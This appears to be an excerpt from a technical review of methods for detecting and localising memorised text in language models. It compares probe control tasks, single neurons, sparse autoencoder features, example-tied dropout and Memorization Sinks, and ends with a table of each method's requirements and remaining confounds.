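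The control task also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer. Slonski's probes, some of which had a hidden layer and were already very accurate at layer 3, could also have relied on word identity. A control task would show how much they could have gained by learning which words are common in memorised text.

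This kind of selectivity differs from a neuron's selectivity for a concept over the things that accompany it. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe's selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether it used spurious features. High selectivity doesn't rule out spurious features either, because a probe that reads only the model's certainty would do well on memorised text and badly on random word tags, and so would look highly selective.

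*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. The control task therefore measures how well a probe can memorise, and a probe could be good at memorising without doing it on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations, which reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy. According to the paper, this avoids having to tune the probe for selectivity.

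A control task should randomise the labels of whatever unit the probe might memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) used control tasks on Pythia 1B. It assigned random labels to individual words for single-word properties, such as frequency, and to whole pairs or triples of words for properties of pairs or triples.

For memorisation, the relevant unit may be the whole passage. A researcher could give each passage a random label and train the probe on half of its tokens. If the probe predicts the labels of the other half, it can recognise individual passages, and a test that puts tokens from the same passage in both the training and test sets will overstate its accuracy. Activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this problem by testing each probe only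 on questions that were not in its training set.

### SAE features compared with neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the unrelated meanings that superposition can give a neuron. The best-known comparison with neurons is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The smallest SAE had about a million features.

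They calculated the correlation between each feature in a random subset of those features and every MLP neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the feature's activation. A search through single neurons would probably have missed most of what these features represent.

The features were also easier to describe than the neurons. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

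These are strong results about typical neurons, but a detector doesn't use a typical one. Slonski chose the best of a very large number of neurons, and a model with mostly obscure neurons could still contain a few clear ones.

One feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how much testing it can take to name a feature correctly. It responded to a misspelled variable in Python, so it might have detected Python errors or typos. The researchers found that it also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not to typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. They didn't establish that it responds to all such errors, and they say it is generally hard to measure how often a feature fails to respond to its concept.

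The threshold still matters. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded most strongly to mentions of the bridge, but it also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. With a low threshold, it would detect those landmarks too.

A feature that responds to only one concept may still not represent the concept it is used to detect. For example, a feature that responds only to legal boilerplate will separate memorised licences from ordinary prose, so it could be mistaken for a memorisation detector. SAE training doesn't prevent this, because it uses no concept labels. The reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested failed in much the same way, by responding to words and phrases that accompany reasoning.

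An SAE can also leave the concept out. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to about a third was missing. A larger set of candidates also makes a high score by chance more likely. If all 34 million features in the largest SAE were useless, the best would still typically reach a Cohen's d of nearly 0.8 with 100 texts in each group, compared with 0.65 for the best of Pythia 1B's neurons if those were all useless too.

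### The case for neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too quickly. The team looked for the smallest set of units that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They tested each set by replacing the activations of all the other units with their averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

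Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of a model's performance on the task they tested, and that they needed no more neurons than SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse by using the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of those coordinates as neurons. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates its activations.

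One experiment used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, multiplying the activation of just one neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because Templeton and colleagues asked whether random neurons are easy to understand, while Arora and colleagues asked whether a small set of chosen neurons is enough for a particular task. Two hundred neurons is very few for a model of this size, but far more than one. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. The results support looking at neurons before training an SAE. They give weaker support for using a single neuron as a detector, because the experiments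 measured effects on the model's answers, not how often a neuron is active when its concept is absent.

A single neuron is easier to justify on practical grounds. The model already calculates its activation, so reading it takes almost no extra compute. The researcher has to choose only a threshold and which side of it indicates the concept, while a linear probe on one layer's neurons in Pythia 1B has 8,193 parameters to fit. Having so little to fit is a real advantage when there are only a few hundred labelled passages.

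A single neuron's advantage over a trained probe is smaller than it looks, because choosing the neuron is also a form of fitting. Picking one of 131,072 neurons takes as much information as answering 17 yes-or-no questions (2¹⁷ = 131,072). That is still a modest amount, and a threshold on one neuron could hardly learn a random tag for every word. But a single neuron can't subtract a confound, so a researcher who finds that it responds to certainty can correct for this only by adding other measurements.

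### Reserving neurons during training

All of these detectors are used on a trained model to find out what it learned. Someone who controls the training can instead decide in advance where the model should store memorised information.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, did this with image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, so that the network could get those labels "right" only by memorising them. In their method, example-tied dropout, some neurons are always active. The others are each tied to particular images and are switched off whenever the network trains on anything else. After training, the researchers switched off all the tied neurons. These are the accuracies before and after:

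| Dataset | Wrongly labelled images | Correctly labelled images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (objects and animals) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The network lost almost all of the false labels and got slightly better at classifying new images. It also lost some correct answers, up to 9.1 percentage points on CIFAR10. Most of the images affected were unusual or ambiguous, or had a wrong label in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorised them too.

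Maini and colleagues also found a way to detect memorised examples in ordinary networks without relying on any one neuron. They switched off the most important neurons for an image one by one until the network's answer changed. This took about 5 neurons on average for wrongly labelled images and 16 for the others. Using this count to detect wrong labels gave an AUROC of 0.89. The neurons differed from image to image, which is a reason to doubt that such networks have one general memorisation neuron.

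In language models, memorisation is harder to separate from ordinary ability. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. Removing the neurons that seemed responsible for the repeated stories also made the model worse at predicting new ones. The damage was much smaller when the memorised text was random tokens. They also prove, for a simplified network, that training tends to store natural text by reusing the features that serve general prediction. If large models do the same, a neuron that responds to memorised speeches may also help predict ordinary text.

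The first attempted solution let repeated stories change only one group of neurons and other stories change only the rest. This didn't work well because the second group couldn't learn from the repeated stories and came to depend on the first group's activations, so removing the first group still did damage.

Memorization Sinks work differently:

1. In each MLP block, most neurons (70% in the main small experiment) are shared and always active. The rest are sinks.
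2. Every sequence has an ID, and a fixed rule uses the ID to decide which sinks are active. In that experiment, it was 30% of them.
3. A repeated sequence has the same ID each time, so it always activates the same sinks.
4. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

The shared neurons learn what many sequences have in common. They also pick up details of particular sequences, but training on other sequences tends to overwrite those details. Each sink trains on fewer sequences, so it keeps the details for longer.

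With the sinks off, the small model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Some of the memorised information therefore stayed in the shared neurons.

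The method has to be part of training from the start, and a document needs the same ID each time it is repeated. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong ID, but was much less effective at 50%. In the larger tests, the ID was a hash of the document's tokens, a number that changes if even one token does. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a licence with different company names, would therefore activate different sinks, and they are a major source of memorised text. Smaller models lost more of their general ability than larger ones, and Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the repeated text.

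### What a sink neuron means

The training procedure guarantees that only sequences whose IDs activate a sink could have changed its weights. There is no known guarantee of this kind for neuron 1857. But a sink is still not a memorisation detector, because it activates for certain IDs whether or not the model has memorised the story. In the small experiment, each sink was active for about 30% of the 20,100 different stories, or roughly 6,000, and only about 30 of those were repeated.

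Ghosal and colleagues designed sinks to remove memorised text. To use them for detection, a researcher could measure the loss on a passage with all sinks off, with the passage's own sinks on, and with another ID's sinks on. If the losses were 2.0, 0.1 and 1.9, the passage's own sinks would hold information about it. The third measurement is needed because turning on any sinks might lower the loss. This would be a causal test for a particular passage, and could distinguish memorisation from certainty much better than an activation can. But it would miss anything memorised by the shared neurons, and the researcher would need to know the passage's ID.

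| Detector | Labels needed | Access to training | Confounds left | Checks still required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron found by search | A modest set, to choose the neuron and threshold | None | Anything that accompanies the label, plus unrelated meanings | Search with shuffled labels, text-only baseline, confident but unmemorised text |
| Trained probe | Many, and the probe copies their errors | None | Anything the training examples don't separate from the label | Control task, whole passages held out, edits that change only the confound |
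| Probe trained on loss | The same, plus the loss on each token | None | The same, with a stronger link to certainty | The same, plus memorised text that the model predicts badly |
| SAE feature | None to train the SAE, some to choose the feature and threshold | None, but training the SAE takes many activations | Anything that accompanies the concept | Search with shuffled labels, counterexamples, a test of how often it misses the concept |
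| Memorization Sinks | No concept labels, but a consistent ID for every sequence | Full, from the start | General language ability stored in the sinks | Comparison with another ID's sinks, a test for memory in the shared neurons, attempts at extraction |
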